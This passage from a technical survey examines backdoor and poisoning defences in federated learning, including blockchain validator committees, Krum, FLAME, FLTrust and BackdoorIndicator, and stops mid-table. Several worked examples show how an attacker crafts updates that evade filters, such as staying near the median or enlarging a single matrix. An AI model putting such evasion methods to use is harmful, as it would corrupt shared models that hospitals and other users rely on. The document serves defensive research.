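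The defence also fails against a malicious majority, which Abed and colleagues acknowledge as a basic limit. With eight sign-flipping nodes among 20, accuracy was 77.6 per cent, although PoCQ excluded 11 per cent of honest updates. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2 per cent and PoCQ excluded 96 per cent of honest updates. The malicious updates all pointed the same way and moved the median, so honest updates looked anomalous. VBFL and LBFL also collapsed with ten such nodes. Attackers that added independent noise could not shift the median together, and accuracy was still 73.1 per cent with 11 of them.

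A committee can have a malicious majority even when most of the network is honest. An honest validator judges an honest node's update by comparing it with the validator's own update and four others. If eight of the 20 nodes are malicious and the assignment is random, at least three of those four updates will be malicious about 21 per cent of the time. The other validators can outvote a mistaken one, but these malicious majorities help explain why honest updates are misjudged even when attackers make up less than half of the network.

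The second limit that Abed and colleagues state is that PoCQ is poor at detecting attacks that stay within the normal range, as the results for LIE, Min-Max and Fang showed. They suggest examining how a node's updates change over time. The third limit is that PoCQ often misses nodes that reuse an update with slight alterations. It removed all four nodes that copied another node's update exactly and all four that resubmitted their own old one. When small changes gave the updates new hashes, PoCQ caught only two of the four nodes that reused their own update and none that copied a neighbour's.

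Abed and colleagues describe the undetected case as a node copying a neighbour's current update. If nodes had to commit to their updates, the copier would need to obtain that update before the deadline, either with the neighbour's help or through a leak. A validator could more easily alter an update it had received in the previous round. The copies did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the copying nodes received credit for training they had not done.

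### A correct verdict on a backdoored update

By recomputing a verdict, a node can confirm that the validator measured the right update and applied the agreed limits. For the backdoored update in the example above, every node could confirm that the four ratios lie between 0.1 and 2.5 and that the cosine is 0.25. The backdoor would still enter the model even though every validator followed the rule, because the checks don't measure how the model classifies a green car or any other trigger.

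FIDELIS has the same limitation. All honest clients use the same judge and the same public data, so a hundred matching votes are the same test repeated a hundred times. The agreement protects against a client that lies about the result, but it doesn't help detect a backdoor that the judge misses.

Abed and colleagues argue that attacks too weak for PoCQ to detect can be tolerated because they do little harm. When they varied the strength of the Gaussian noise, PoCQ excluded 13 per cent of poisoned updates at a noise level of 0.002 and 93 per cent at 0.004, and the weaker noise hardly affected accuracy. Their argument is reasonable for random noise, which largely cancels out in the average, but it does not apply to backdoors, because a backdoor attacker pushes the same parameters in a chosen direction every time and wants accuracy to stay high.

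PoCQ's size test would obstruct the simplest form of model replacement, which enlarges the whole update. However, the published rule accepts an update with only one suspicious matrix. In the network used for the experiments, the second-to-last matrix contains more than 96 per cent of all parameters. An attacker could train the other three matrices normally and enlarge the change to that one by any amount. Only the direction test could then reject the update, and it allows changes that are unrelated to those of other nodes. Abed and colleagues did not test such an attack. Limiting the size of every matrix would close this gap, but would also exclude some of the honest nodes with unusual data that the one-matrix exception protects.

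A blockchain-based system can test for backdoors directly. *Entropy-guided meta-learning defense against data poisoning attacks in blockchain-assisted federated learning*, a thesis, describes an anomaly check based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and reports better resistance to both backdoors and untargeted attacks. With client validation, however, there is a trade-off between testing the model's behaviour on private data and letting everyone verify the result. BaFFLe's class-by-class errors and CrowdGuard's hidden-layer distances depend on private data that may happen to reveal a backdoor, and other nodes cannot recompute those results without the data. PoCQ's norms are easy for everyone to check because they don't measure how the model behaves on any data.

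## Comparison with filtering at the server

PoCQ's size and direction tests use no client data, so one trusted server could run them just as well, without committees, votes or a ledger. Filtering at the server is simpler for the clients, and it can exclude a single attacker without discarding the other clients' updates. Client validation takes more work, so it is worthwhile only if it catches backdoors that a server would miss or keeps honest updates that a server would discard.

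### A filter that drops the wrong client

Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients send updates. Three honest clients with similar data send (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1). A fourth honest client has rare data, which mainly affect the second parameter, and sends (0, 1). The fifth client is malicious and sends (0.9, −0.1), an update trained to add a backdoor while staying close to what the others are likely to send.

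A simple filter takes the median of each coordinate and rejects any update too far from the point these medians form. Sorted from lowest to highest, the first coordinates are 0, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and the second are −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1, so the point is (0.9, 0).

| Update | Sender | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Honest | 0.10 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | Honest | 0.10 |
| (1.1, −0.1) | Honest | 0.22 |
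| (0, 1) | Honest, rare data | 1.35 |
| (0.9, −0.1) | Malicious | 0.10 |

With a limit of 0.5, the server drops the client with rare data and keeps the attacker, whose update is as close to the median as any other. No other limit would help, because any limit that rejects the poisoned update also rejects all the honest ones.

Filtering even makes the average worse here. The four honest updates average (0.75, 0.25). Without a filter, the average of all five updates is (0.78, 0.18), which is 0.08 away from the honest result. After the filter removes the honest outlier, the average is (0.975, −0.025), which is 0.36 away. The attacker's share of the average also rises from a fifth to a quarter.

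*FedDLAD* proposes a detection method with two successive outlier checks and defines two types of error. An "insider threat" is a malicious client that remains in the trusted group, and "benign exclusion" is the rejection of a legitimate client.

The example is deliberately difficult for the filter. A real attacker has to hide in millions of dimensions and usually does not know the honest updates exactly. Staying close to the honest updates also limits how strongly one update can plant a backdoor. If the attacker enlarged its update fivefold to (4.5, −0.5), it would be 3.5 away from the new median and the filter would easily remove it.

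### Krum and other rules based on distance

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. For $n$ clients, of which the server expects at most $m$ to be malicious, the score of update $U_i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert U_i - U_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-m-2$ updates nearest to $U_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. The rule requires $2m + 2 < n$, so with 20 clients it allows for at most eight attackers.

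With five clients and one attacker, each score covers two neighbours. The update (1, 0) scores 0.04. The other two typical honest updates and the poisoned one all score 0.06, while the outlier scores 3.62. Krum therefore picks the honest update (1, 0), and the backdoor does not enter the model.

The margin is small, though. An attacker that knew the honest updates could send (0.92, 0) instead. That update would score 0.017 against 0.026 for (1, 0), so Krum would select it. The server would then apply the attacker's update in full, whereas averaging would have combined it with the other four.

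Ignoring most of the clients also lowers accuracy. García-Márquez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 200 clients and trained without any attack. Plain averaging reached 97 per cent accuracy, while Krum reached 84 per cent. The loss was smaller on easier tasks, about five percentage points for pictures of clothing and three for handwritten digits.

They also tested two related rules. Their version of Bulyan averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, which keeps more of the honest clients' work but gives an attacker five places to get an update in. Their version of the geometric median picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. (The true geometric median is a central point that need not match any client's update.) In the five-update example, their version picks (0.9, 0.1). It also counts the distance to the outlier, which favours updates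 on the outlier's side.

### Clustering, clipping and noise in FLAME

FLAME, from 2022, combines three steps that deal with different kinds of attack.

1. The server compares the directions of the submitted models and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know their number in advance. It keeps the main cluster.
2. It calculates the median length of the updates and shrinks any longer update to that length.
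3. It adds random noise to the averaged model, to disrupt whatever remains of a backdoor.

The first step removes updates that point in an unusual direction, and the second limits model replacement. The third adds noise to deal with small changes that pass both. There must be enough noise to remove the backdoor, but not so much that it damages the model.

When applied to the five updates, the first step again removes the honest outlier instead of the poisoned update, because the poisoned update points only about 6 degrees away from (1, 0), while the outlier is at a right angle to (1, 0). The median length is 1, so the second step shrinks only the honest update (1.1, −0.1). The poisoned update has a length of 0.91 and passes unchanged, so any protection against it has to come from the noise.

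### A small trusted dataset in FLTrust

Krum and FLAME judge clients only by comparison with one another. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, gives the server a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset and trains the current model on it in every round, which produces a server update $U_0$. Each client's weight depends on how closely its update points in the same direction:

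$$w_i = \max\{0, \cos(U_i, U_0)\}, \qquad G' = G + \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_i w_i\, \frac{\lVert U_0 \rVert}{\lVert U_i \rVert}\, U_i.$$

The server gives no weight to any update at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the server's own update. It also rescales every update to the length of its own, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging one.

If the server's data resemble those of the majority and $U_0$ is (1, 0), the poisoned update gets a weight of 0.99 and the honest outlier gets 0. If the server's data also included some of the rare cases, $U_0$ might be (0.8, 0.6). The outlier's weight would rise to 0.6, but the poisoned update would still have a weight of 0.73. Better server data would therefore let the honest client contribute without excluding the attacker. The rescaling would also lengthen the poisoned update slightly, from 0.91 to 1.

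A reference update shows which way honest training tends to move the model, so it is little help in detecting a backdoor that moves the model almost the same way. This is consistent with Tusar and Sazid's tests on network traffic, in which defences with a trusted server dataset failed against strong triggers. The approach also requires the server to have suitable data, which Rieger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

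### Planting a test in the model with BackdoorIndicator

In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) have the server test each submitted model on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which are unrelated to the clients' task and do not resemble anything in the training data. The method relies on their experimental finding that planting a second backdoor with the same target label helps an earlier one survive.

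1. Before the round, the server trains the global model to give chosen labels to a set of OOD images. This is the indicator task, which is in effect a harmless backdoor. If the clients classify cars, birds and frogs, the server might teach the model to label certain pictures of handwritten letters "bird".
2. The clients download the model and train it as usual.
3. The server tests every returned model on the OOD images and calculates the accuracy for each label.
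4. If the accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold, the server treats the client as malicious and that label as the attacker's target.

An honest client trains on ordinary photographs, so the model gradually forgets the labels it learned for the letters. A client that trains the model to label green cars as birds also strengthens the link between unusual inputs and "bird", so the indicator remains. The server does not need to know the trigger or the target in advance.

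This should work on the poisoned update in the example, because the test does not depend on how far an update is from the others. It also avoids the main obstacle to FLTrust, because it needs no clean data from the clients' task. Li and Dai report that the method consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with, across many settings. They assume that every backdoor input is out of distribution relative to ordinary data. This is easy to accept for an image with a strange pattern added, but less so for a green car, which an honest client could have photographed.

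*Coward* (2025) criticises the reliance on OOD images for a different reason. Neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence. An honest client with mostly bird photographs might return a model that labels nearly every letter "bird", and the server would mistake this bias for a surviving indicator. According to *Coward*, planting the indicator makes this vulnerability worse. Its own detector relies on a different interaction between backdoors.

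### When validators' private data would do better

Private data could help with both mistakes in the five-update example. The client with rare data would be safer in BaFFLe, because BaFFLe's validators judge the aggregated model rather than individual updates. They would test the result of applying (0.78, 0.18), which includes that client's outlying update. CrowdGuard would check the outlier individually, but the experiments suggest that it would usually pass. CrowdGuard kept every honest model even when each client held a single class, a setting where Krum completely failed to keep the backdoor out.

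Whether a vote catches the poisoned update depends on how many clients have enough images that the backdoor affects. Suppose only those clients notice the poisoned update, and the server draws 10 validators with a quorum threshold of 5.

| Clients whose data reveal the backdoor | Chance that at least five of ten validators notice |
|---|---|
| 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 20% | 3% |

Varied data therefore help a vote only if many clients hold data that reveal the backdoor, or if the backdoor also disturbs how the model handles ordinary images. A server with a good test set could also find a backdoor that half the clients' data would reveal. When BaFFLe's server tested alone, it caught most attacks but raised many more false alarms.

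Private data offer little direct help against a pixel pattern that appears in nobody's images, because validators can detect only the pattern's side effects. BackdoorIndicator or a search for triggers, as in ARGUS, would be more promising against such a pattern.

A committee that scores single updates by overall accuracy would probably repeat the filter's mistake, rejecting (0, 1) and accepting the poisoned (0.9, −0.1).

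### Consensus combined with robust rules

A blockchain does not have to replace filtering. Resilient Federated Chain (RFC), which García-Márquez and colleagues developed from Proof of Federated Learning, uses both. As in the older design, clients train in separate pools and the blockchain nodes choose one pool's model. RFC makes two parts of this interchangeable: the rule $\mathcal{R}$ that combines updates within a pool, and the measure $\mathcal{E}$ by which the nodes compare the results on validation data. If $L_{i,j}^t$ is the model from client $j$ in pool $i$, round $t$ produces

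$$L_i^t = \mathcal{R}(\{L_{i,j}^t\}_j), \qquad L^t = \arg\max_i\, \mathcal{E}(L_i^t).$$

This is Proof of Federated Learning when $\mathcal{R}$ is averaging and $\mathcal{E}$ is accuracy. If $\mathcal{R}$ is Krum, a poisoned update first has to get past the filter in its pool, and the pool's model then has to beat the other pools' models before it goes on the chain. An attacker cannot directly influence pools it does not belong to.

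The drawback is that most of the training is wasted. If 75 clients formed five equal pools, the new model would use the work of 15 and discard that of 60. García-Márquez and colleagues acknowledge that excluding a pool can reduce the diversity of the data when clients differ greatly, but consider this acceptable in a hostile environment.

Their results for backdoor attacks list main-task accuracy, main-task loss, backdoor accuracy and backdoor loss, in that order. Each cell in the table below gives main-task accuracy followed by backdoor accuracy. The figures come from the last of 100 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with the nodes selecting the model with the lowest loss.

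| Rule for combining updates | Single server | Pools, attackers in one | Pools, attackers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 87% / 91% | 91% / 76% | 87% / 89% |
| Krum | 81% / 69% | 85% / 70% | 86% / 72% |
| Bulyan | 88% / 73% | 89% / 75% | 89% / 74% |
| Geometric median | 84% / 71% | 87% / 71% | 86% / 74% |

In the first row, the two columns with pools show results for Proof of Federated Learning, which again helped only when some pools had no attackers.

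In the other three rows, adding pools raised main-task accuracy by one to five percentage points but did not lower backdoor accuracy. The filter provided the protection, and a single server could have run it without a blockchain. The chain has other uses, such as removing the single point of failure, but these figures do not support the claim that it makes robust rules better at stopping backdoors.

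It is hard to tell how well the filters themselves worked. Backdoor accuracy stayed at around 70 per cent, but García-Márquez and colleagues give no figure for a clean model, which would have shown how much of that accuracy came from the attack and how much from the way they measured it.

The test also favoured filters. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the rule for combining updates, but the attackers in the experiments used a fixed pattern and enlarged their updates, which is the kind of attack that distance rules detect best. Even when every pool contained attackers, the researchers made sure that at least one pool met its rule's conditions, such as Krum's limit on the number of attackers.

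### What informed attackers do to current filters

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested filters against attackers who adapt. They classify backdoor attacks by the expected distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust averaging rules work well when this distance is large, because the malicious updates stand out. Removal methods, which clean the model after averaging, work well when the distance is small, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears after a little more training on clean data.

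An attacker can get some backdoors past either kind of defence alone. Suppose a filter rejects every update more than 0.5 away from the honest average, and extra training removes every backdoor less than 0.3 away. An attacker facing only the filter can plant a backdoor at any distance up to 0.5, but one facing both defences has to stay between 0.3 and 0.5. If the extra training could remove backdoors up to a distance of 0.6, no backdoor would survive both defences. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences can stop every backdoor in this way.

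The attackers in their experiments knew the rule and its settings, and saw every honest update before sending their own. This let them simulate the filter and search for the most damaging update it would accept, much like the change from (0.9, −0.1) to (0.92, 0) in the Krum example. Where a filter used a more complicated score, the attackers added that score to their training objective, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done.

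The main experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each filter, first alone and then combined with extra training. The last two columns refer to the combination. No number of attackers broke the first three filters, so for those the two columns give the results of the strongest attack.

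| Filter | Attackers needed, filter alone | Attackers needed, with extra training | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures and keeps the 30 per cent of updates with the best scores. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages.

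Four or fewer attackers were enough to defeat each filter when it was used alone. With eight, the backdoor reached at least 98 per cent accuracy against every filter, while the model remained accurate enough to use. FLAME's three steps made it somewhat harder to break than Krum, but Fenaux and colleagues explain that it is still vulnerable to many attackers who each make subtle changes.

These attackers are stronger than most real ones, since a client would not normally see the others' updates before the deadline. The results show that a filter can fail even when most clients are honest, but not how often filters would fail in practice. The evidence also covers fewer defences than the paper's summary suggests. Fenaux and colleagues describe attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven of those attacks, and for four filters from 2025 they rely on the filters' similarity to ones that had already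 failed.

### Filtering first and cleaning afterwards

In the combined defence, the server trains the aggregated model further on a small clean dataset, using a learning rate that rises and falls on a fixed schedule. In the main experiment this dataset had 2,000 images, which was 4 per cent of the training data and less than an average client held. An earlier version of the method, designed for ordinary centralised training, often destroyed the federated model's parameters, so Fenaux and colleagues limited the size of each step.

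The server cannot measure backdoor accuracy, so it cannot detect when the backdoor has gone. It trains for 100 passes through the data and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary images. In the experiments with the three best combinations, this was also the most accurate version with backdoor accuracy below 50 per cent.

Fenaux and colleagues call the combinations with FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics "undefeated", apparently because backdoor accuracy stayed below the 50 per cent threshold. But the combination with Multi-Metrics still gave the attacker's answer for over a third of the backdoor inputs. A bank would probably not consider its loan model secure if it approved a third of the fraudulent applications containing the trigger.

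The three combinations also remained effective on handwritten digits and when the clients' data were uneven, where backdoor accuracy was between 12.6 and 37.9 per cent. Older attacks that did not adapt to the defence mostly stayed below 4 per cent backdoor accuracy. The exception was model replacement against the combination with Krum, which reached 21.7 per cent. The combinations reduced main-task accuracy somewhat. With eight attackers, FLAME alone was 80.1 per cent accurate, and extra training lowered this to 74.9 per cent.

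Fenaux and colleagues reason that the best attack on a filter must also be the best attack on the combined defence, since in both cases the attacker wants to get as far from the honest average as the filter allows. This holds only if distance is all that matters. Two backdoors at the same distance could differ in how well they survive further training, and an attacker could train for one that lasts. Such an attacker would test the combined defence harder than one who optimises only against the filter.

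Privacy limits the choice of filter. FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics require access to individual updates. A limit on update length can work with secure aggregation, because a client can prove cryptographically that its update is short enough without revealing it. The extra training needs only the aggregated model. However, four attackers among 20 clients defeated the combination of length limit and extra training. Systems that must hide individual updates therefore have the most to gain from validation by clients, and a vote on the model after the extra training would be compatible with both steps. Fenaux and colleagues did not test any form of client validation. Their attackers knew the honest updates, but would not necessarily know what the validators' private data contain.

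### The defences side by side

A few experiments compare validators directly with server-side filters. Those on CrowdGuard included Krum and the median, and those on ARGUS included Multi-Krum. None of the experiments described so far compares BaFFLe or CrowdGuard with FLAME, FLTrust, BackdoorIndicator or the combination of filtering and extra training. None compares FIDELIS or PoCQ with a server-side filter on a backdoor attack. Researchers could make these comparisons using *BackFed* (2025), a standardised benchmark suite for backdoor attacks in federated learning.

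A lower percentage in one paper does not show that its defence is better than another paper's, because the tests differed. CrowdGuard's standard test had nine attackers among 20 clients with one class each, and the attackers did not know the other clients' updates. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, the attackers knew the others' updates, but most of the tests used evenly mixed data. García-Márquez and colleagues used 75 clients per round and a measure of backdoor accuracy that stayed high under every defence.

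The table therefore describes the evidence in words. "Secure aggregation" means the ordinary kind, in which the server learns only the sum of the updates.

| Defence | Data needed for the check | Works with secure aggregation | Can remove one culprit | Main extra cost | Evidence on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | None | No | Yes, along with most honest updates | Lost accuracy | One informed attacker broke it |
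| FLAME | None | No | Yes | Clustering and added noise | Two informed attackers broke it |
| FLTrust | Small clean set at the server | No | Yes, by giving it no weight | One more training run per round | Similar defences failed against strong triggers |
| BackdoorIndicator | Unrelated data at the server | No | Yes | Planting and testing the indicator | Good in its own tests, but a later paper criticises its use of unrelated data |
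| Filter plus extra training | Small clean set at the server | Only with a limit on update length | Yes, with most filters | Up to 100 passes over the clean data | Three of six combinations held against informed attackers |
| BaFFLe | Validators' private data | Yes | No | Downloading past models | Good in its own tests, failed in CrowdGuard's |
| CrowdGuard | Validators' private data | No, enclaves hide the updates instead | Yes | Special hardware and heavy traffic | Near-perfect in its own tests |
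| ARGUS | Neighbours' private data | No | Yes | Much slower training | Good against small patterns, but does not cover semantic backdoors |
| Committee scores and VBFL | Validators' private data | No | Yes | Many accuracy tests | No backdoor test |
| Voting with stakes | Voters' private data | Not as designed | No | Honest proposers lose stakes | No backdoor test |
| FIDELIS | Public dataset | No | Yes | Every client checks every update | No backdoor test |
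| PoCQ | None | No | Yes | Sending updates to several validators | No backdoor test |
| Resilient Federated Chain | Public validation set | No, with robust rules | Yes, with robust rules | Discarding all but one pool's work | Filters helped, but the chain added nothing to them |
| Ledger of updates (Preuveneers and colleagues) | None | No | Only after an investigation | Storage on every node | No attack tested |

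## What each protocol must trust its validators to do

These defences work only if the validators do their job. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model to read X-rays, and one of them receives a new version to validate. The others depend on that hospital, and on whoever chose it as validator, in four ways.

1. It has to vote honestly. It might instead approve an accomplice's backdoor or reject a competitor's good update. Abed and colleagues call the second kind of lie "bad-mouthing" and suggest a motive, which is that institutions can gain rewards and influence by pushing rivals out.
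2. Its data have to reveal the attack. If the backdoor affects only children's X-rays and the hospital treats only adults, an honest vote to accept will be wrong.
3. It must not exploit the models it sees, for example to find out which patients another hospital trained on.
4. Whoever selects the validators and counts the votes has to be honest too. A dishonest server could give the job to accomplices or ignore the result.

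A remedy for one of these problems rarely helps with the others. For example, requiring a stake may discourage validators from lying, but the hospital would still lack X-rays of children. The table compares the systems on all four points and shows what happens to a validator that lies.

| System | Dishonest validators tolerated | What has to reveal the attack | What validators see | Who selects them and counts | Cost of a false vote |
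|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | At most 4 of 10, fewer if honest ones err | Private data of several validators | Aggregated models | The server | None |
| CrowdGuard | Just under half | Private data, through the hidden layers | Nothing, if the enclaves hold | An attested program at the server | The server ignores the vote |
| ARGUS | Depends on their place in the network | Neighbours' private images | Neighbours' models | The network layout, and each node for itself | None |
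| Li and colleagues' committee | Under half of the committee | Members' private data | Every update | The previous committee's scores | None automatic |
| VBFL | Under half of the validators | Validators' test data | Every worker's model | Random roles, and the miner with the most stake | None, and the liar still earns rewards |
| Dong and colleagues' voting | Under half of the voters | Voters' private data | The aggregated model, and updates on the chain | Random draw and a smart contract | The stake, if the liar's side loses |
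| FIDELIS | Under half of all clients | Public dataset and the chosen judge | Every update | All clients vote and record their votes | None described |
| PoCQ | 9 of 20 in a test of false rejections | Differences from other updates | About five updates per round | The previous block's hash, and all nodes | Permanent removal, if the evidence contradicts the vote |

The figures for how many lying validators a protocol can tolerate hold only if the honest validators judge correctly, so the actual tolerance is lower when honest validators have unsuitable data. In six of the eight systems, a validator that votes falsely faces no automatic penalty and can try again in the next round.

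Sharing validation data avoids the differences between validators but makes them all depend on the same dataset. Rangwala and colleagues describe Proof of Quality, in which the participant whose model scores highest on a shared dataset leads the round and averages the updates. If an attacker corrupts that dataset, all the honest validators reach the same wrong verdict. Splitting the data among several validators could reduce this risk, and hashes could detect changes, but hashes do not help if the data were bad from the start. This is a risk in FIDELIS, where Carney and colleagues assume that nobody can modify the public dataset but let the applicant who orders the model supply it.

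### The risk of an unlucky draw

Even if most clients are honest, a random draw can produce a committee full of malicious ones. If $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $n$ validators, the chance that at least $k$ of them are malicious is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{N-M}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

When 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten clients serve as validators, five or more of the validators are malicious in about 2.5 per cent of rounds.

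The quorum determines what five malicious validators can do. In BaFFLe, with a quorum of 5, they can reject any clean model, but they cannot get a poisoned model accepted if all five honest validators recognise it. That would take six malicious validators, which happens in about 0.4 per cent of rounds. If one honest validator misses the backdoor, five are enough. The attacker may need only one success, because BaFFLe then uses the backdoored model as its reference for the next round.

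The next table shows how committee size changes the risk when 20 or 40 of 100 clients are malicious. The middle column uses the stricter limit of one third that applies to many ledgers.

| Committee size | Half or more malicious, 20 of 100 | A third or more malicious, 20 of 100 | Half or more malicious, 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 26% | 31% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 11% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 6.4% | 22% |
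| 40 | Practically 0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |

A larger committee resembles the whole population more closely, so it helps most when the malicious share is well below the limit. With 40 malicious clients, ten validators are riskier than five, because attackers need three of five seats (60 per cent) but only five of ten (50 per cent). Larger committees also use more bandwidth. If 40 BaFFLe validators each downloaded 200 MB of past models, the server would send 8 GB per round, four times as much as for ten.

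FIDELIS does not have this risk as long as every client votes on every update, but the smaller groups that Carney and colleagues suggest for later versions would introduce it.

These probabilities also assume that nobody influences the draw. In BaFFLe the server makes the draw, and the clients must trust that it is random. PoCQ's assignment by the previous block's hash is meant to prevent such manipulation. It does so for most nodes, but the leader who assembled the previous block might still be able to influence the draw. A block contains a timestamp, so a dishonest leader could try slightly different times until the hash produced a committee that favoured the attackers. If 2.5 per cent of draws favour the attackers, a leader who tried 100 versions would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. PoCQ picks its leader by a lottery weighted by reputation, so attackers would get this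 chance only in some rounds.

### Why a shared record needs more than a majority

In BaFFLe, one server counts all the votes. A ledger has no central counter, so a dishonest node can tell some nodes that an update passed and others that it failed. Nodes that may misbehave in any such way are called Byzantine. When messages can arrive late, classical protocols reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine.

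The limit follows from two requirements. Let $n$ be the number of nodes and $f$ the number of dishonest ones. The dishonest nodes may stay silent, so the network must be able to decide with $n - f$ signatures. Any two groups of that size have at least

$$2(n-f) - n = n - 2f$$

members in common. If all of these are dishonest, they can sign one version of the record with the first group and a conflicting version with the second. To prevent this, the overlap has to contain at least one honest node, so $n - 2f > f$, or $n > 3f$.

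Suppose nine nodes include three liars, and six signatures are enough to confirm an entry. Three honest nodes and the three liars sign "accepted", while the other three honest nodes and the same liars sign "rejected", so both versions are confirmed. With ten nodes and three liars, an entry needs seven signatures. Any two groups of seven share at least four nodes, so they share at least one honest node. That node will sign only one version, so the two versions cannot both be confirmed.

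A blockchain system may have to meet this limit as well as the one for judging models. If the same 20 nodes vote on updates and keep a ledger of this kind, a majority vote can withstand nine dishonest nodes, but the ledger can withstand only six. Seven dishonest nodes could therefore disrupt the record even if they lost every vote on a model.

Meeting the limit ensures only that honest nodes record the same thing. If all 20 hospitals were honest but none had X-rays of children, they could unanimously accept the backdoored model. Adding more honest hospitals without such X-rays would make the agreement more robust but would not improve the decision.

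### Nine dishonest validators in PoCQ

In the test by Abed and colleagues, PoCQ removed nine dishonest validators from a network of 20 nodes, or 45 per cent. This is above the Byzantine limit of a third but does not contradict it, because the test concerned how many validators can falsely reject updates before they outvote the honest ones.

If five of the other 19 nodes check an honest node's update, at least three of them are dishonest in 44 per cent of cases, enough to win a simple majority vote. These majorities do not decide the outcome in PoCQ, because it discards any vote that contradicts the validator's own published evidence before counting the rest.

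The nine nodes lied only in their votes, so the test does not show how many dishonest nodes the ledger could withstand. It also does not show how many validators could approve an accomplice's backdoor before the defence fails, since the backdoored update may well pass PoCQ's tests.

PoCQ also relies on the leader to average the accepted updates. The block lists which updates count but leaves out the model's parameters, so the ledger alone does not show whether the leader averaged the updates correctly.

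### Virtual voting without ballots

*Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) avoids electing a new committee for each decision. Nodes exchange models by gossip, meaning each node passes models to a neighbour, which passes them on. The sender and receiver both sign a receipt for every transfer. Some nodes, called full nodes, collect only the receipts, not the models, and assemble the receipts into a graph showing which node had seen which model and when.

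The full nodes can compute from this graph how each node would vote, so no node has to send a ballot. The following procedure uses 15 nodes, six of which are full nodes.

1. A node gains a virtual vote once the history behind its latest transfer includes the starting records of at least 11 nodes.
2. It votes for a model if that history includes the model's original record.
3. In later stages, its vote follows the majority of the earlier votes in its history.
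4. A full node confirms a model when it finds a later vote whose history contains at least 11 votes in favour.
5. Nodes may use the model once five of the six full nodes have confirmed it.

The numbers 11 and 5 are the smallest whole numbers above two thirds of 15 and 6, respectively. Full nodes with the same receipts always calculate the same votes. Full nodes still exchange short signed confirmations because some may have received more receipts than others.

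Taherpour and Wang state that this procedure certifies where a model came from, not whether it is safe. Nodes therefore check a model's size and direction before passing it on. After the vote, each node also runs the confirmed models on private data, compares their outputs with those of its own model from the previous round, and drops any model whose outputs differ by an unusually large amount. Taherpour and Wang prove that this last check removes every malicious model if malicious models are in the minority and their outputs differ clearly more than those of honest models. The second condition is doubtful for a backdoored model, because its outputs change little on inputs without the trigger.

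In the standard experiment, two of the 15 nodes were Byzantine and one was lazy, meaning it resubmitted old updates. On handwritten digits, the checks together caught 96 per cent of invalid models and wrongly rejected 0.35 per cent of valid ones. The attacks included a backdoor triggered by a small white square, but Taherpour and Wang give no separate detection rate for it and did not measure backdoor accuracy. The 96 per cent may therefore be weak evidence that the checks catch backdoors.

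The method also still depends on a kind of committee, because the full nodes make the final decision. It tolerates four Byzantine nodes among all 15, but only one among the six full nodes. If four of the 15 were Byzantine, a random selection of six full nodes would include at least two of them in 54 per cent of cases. Taherpour and Wang leave better ways of selecting full nodes to future work.

### One attacker under many names

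All these limits apply to the number of identities, but in a Sybil attack a single party takes part under many identities. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 clients are malicious. If the attacker registers another 60 accounts, 80 of 160 clients are malicious, and the chance that they fill at least half of a ten-member committee rises from 2.5 to 63 per cent.

A permissioned network can prevent this by admitting only known organisations, if the administrator checks them properly. Open networks often require a stake instead, so every additional identity costs money. Rangwala and colleagues object that stake measures wealth, and that a participant with a large stake but poor data could dominate the decisions.

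Staking can even reward a large enough Sybil attack. Suppose 45 honest voters each stake eight tokens under Dong and colleagues' rules, and an attacker enters 46 false voters with the same stake each. The attacker needs 368 tokens upfront, but wins the vote by 46 to 45, gets those tokens back and also collects the honest voters' 360.

Reputation takes longer to acquire, but it puts new honest hospitals at a disadvantage, and a patient attacker can behave well until its reputation is high and then attack. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar make this objection in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) and test verified identity as an alternative.

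The system relies on an authority, such as a medical licensing board, to check a hospital's licence and sign a digital credential for the hospital's account on the ledger. In each round, the hospital writes the hash of its update to a smart contract, which rejects accounts without a valid credential. The aggregator uses only updates that match an admitted hash.

Tertulino and colleagues divided 546,028 hospital admissions from the MIMIC-IV research database among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. False hospitals joined from round 10 and trained on real records with the labels reversed. The table gives AUROC values after 50 rounds, averaged over three runs. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other too closely.

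| Defence | 5 false hospitals | 10 false hospitals |
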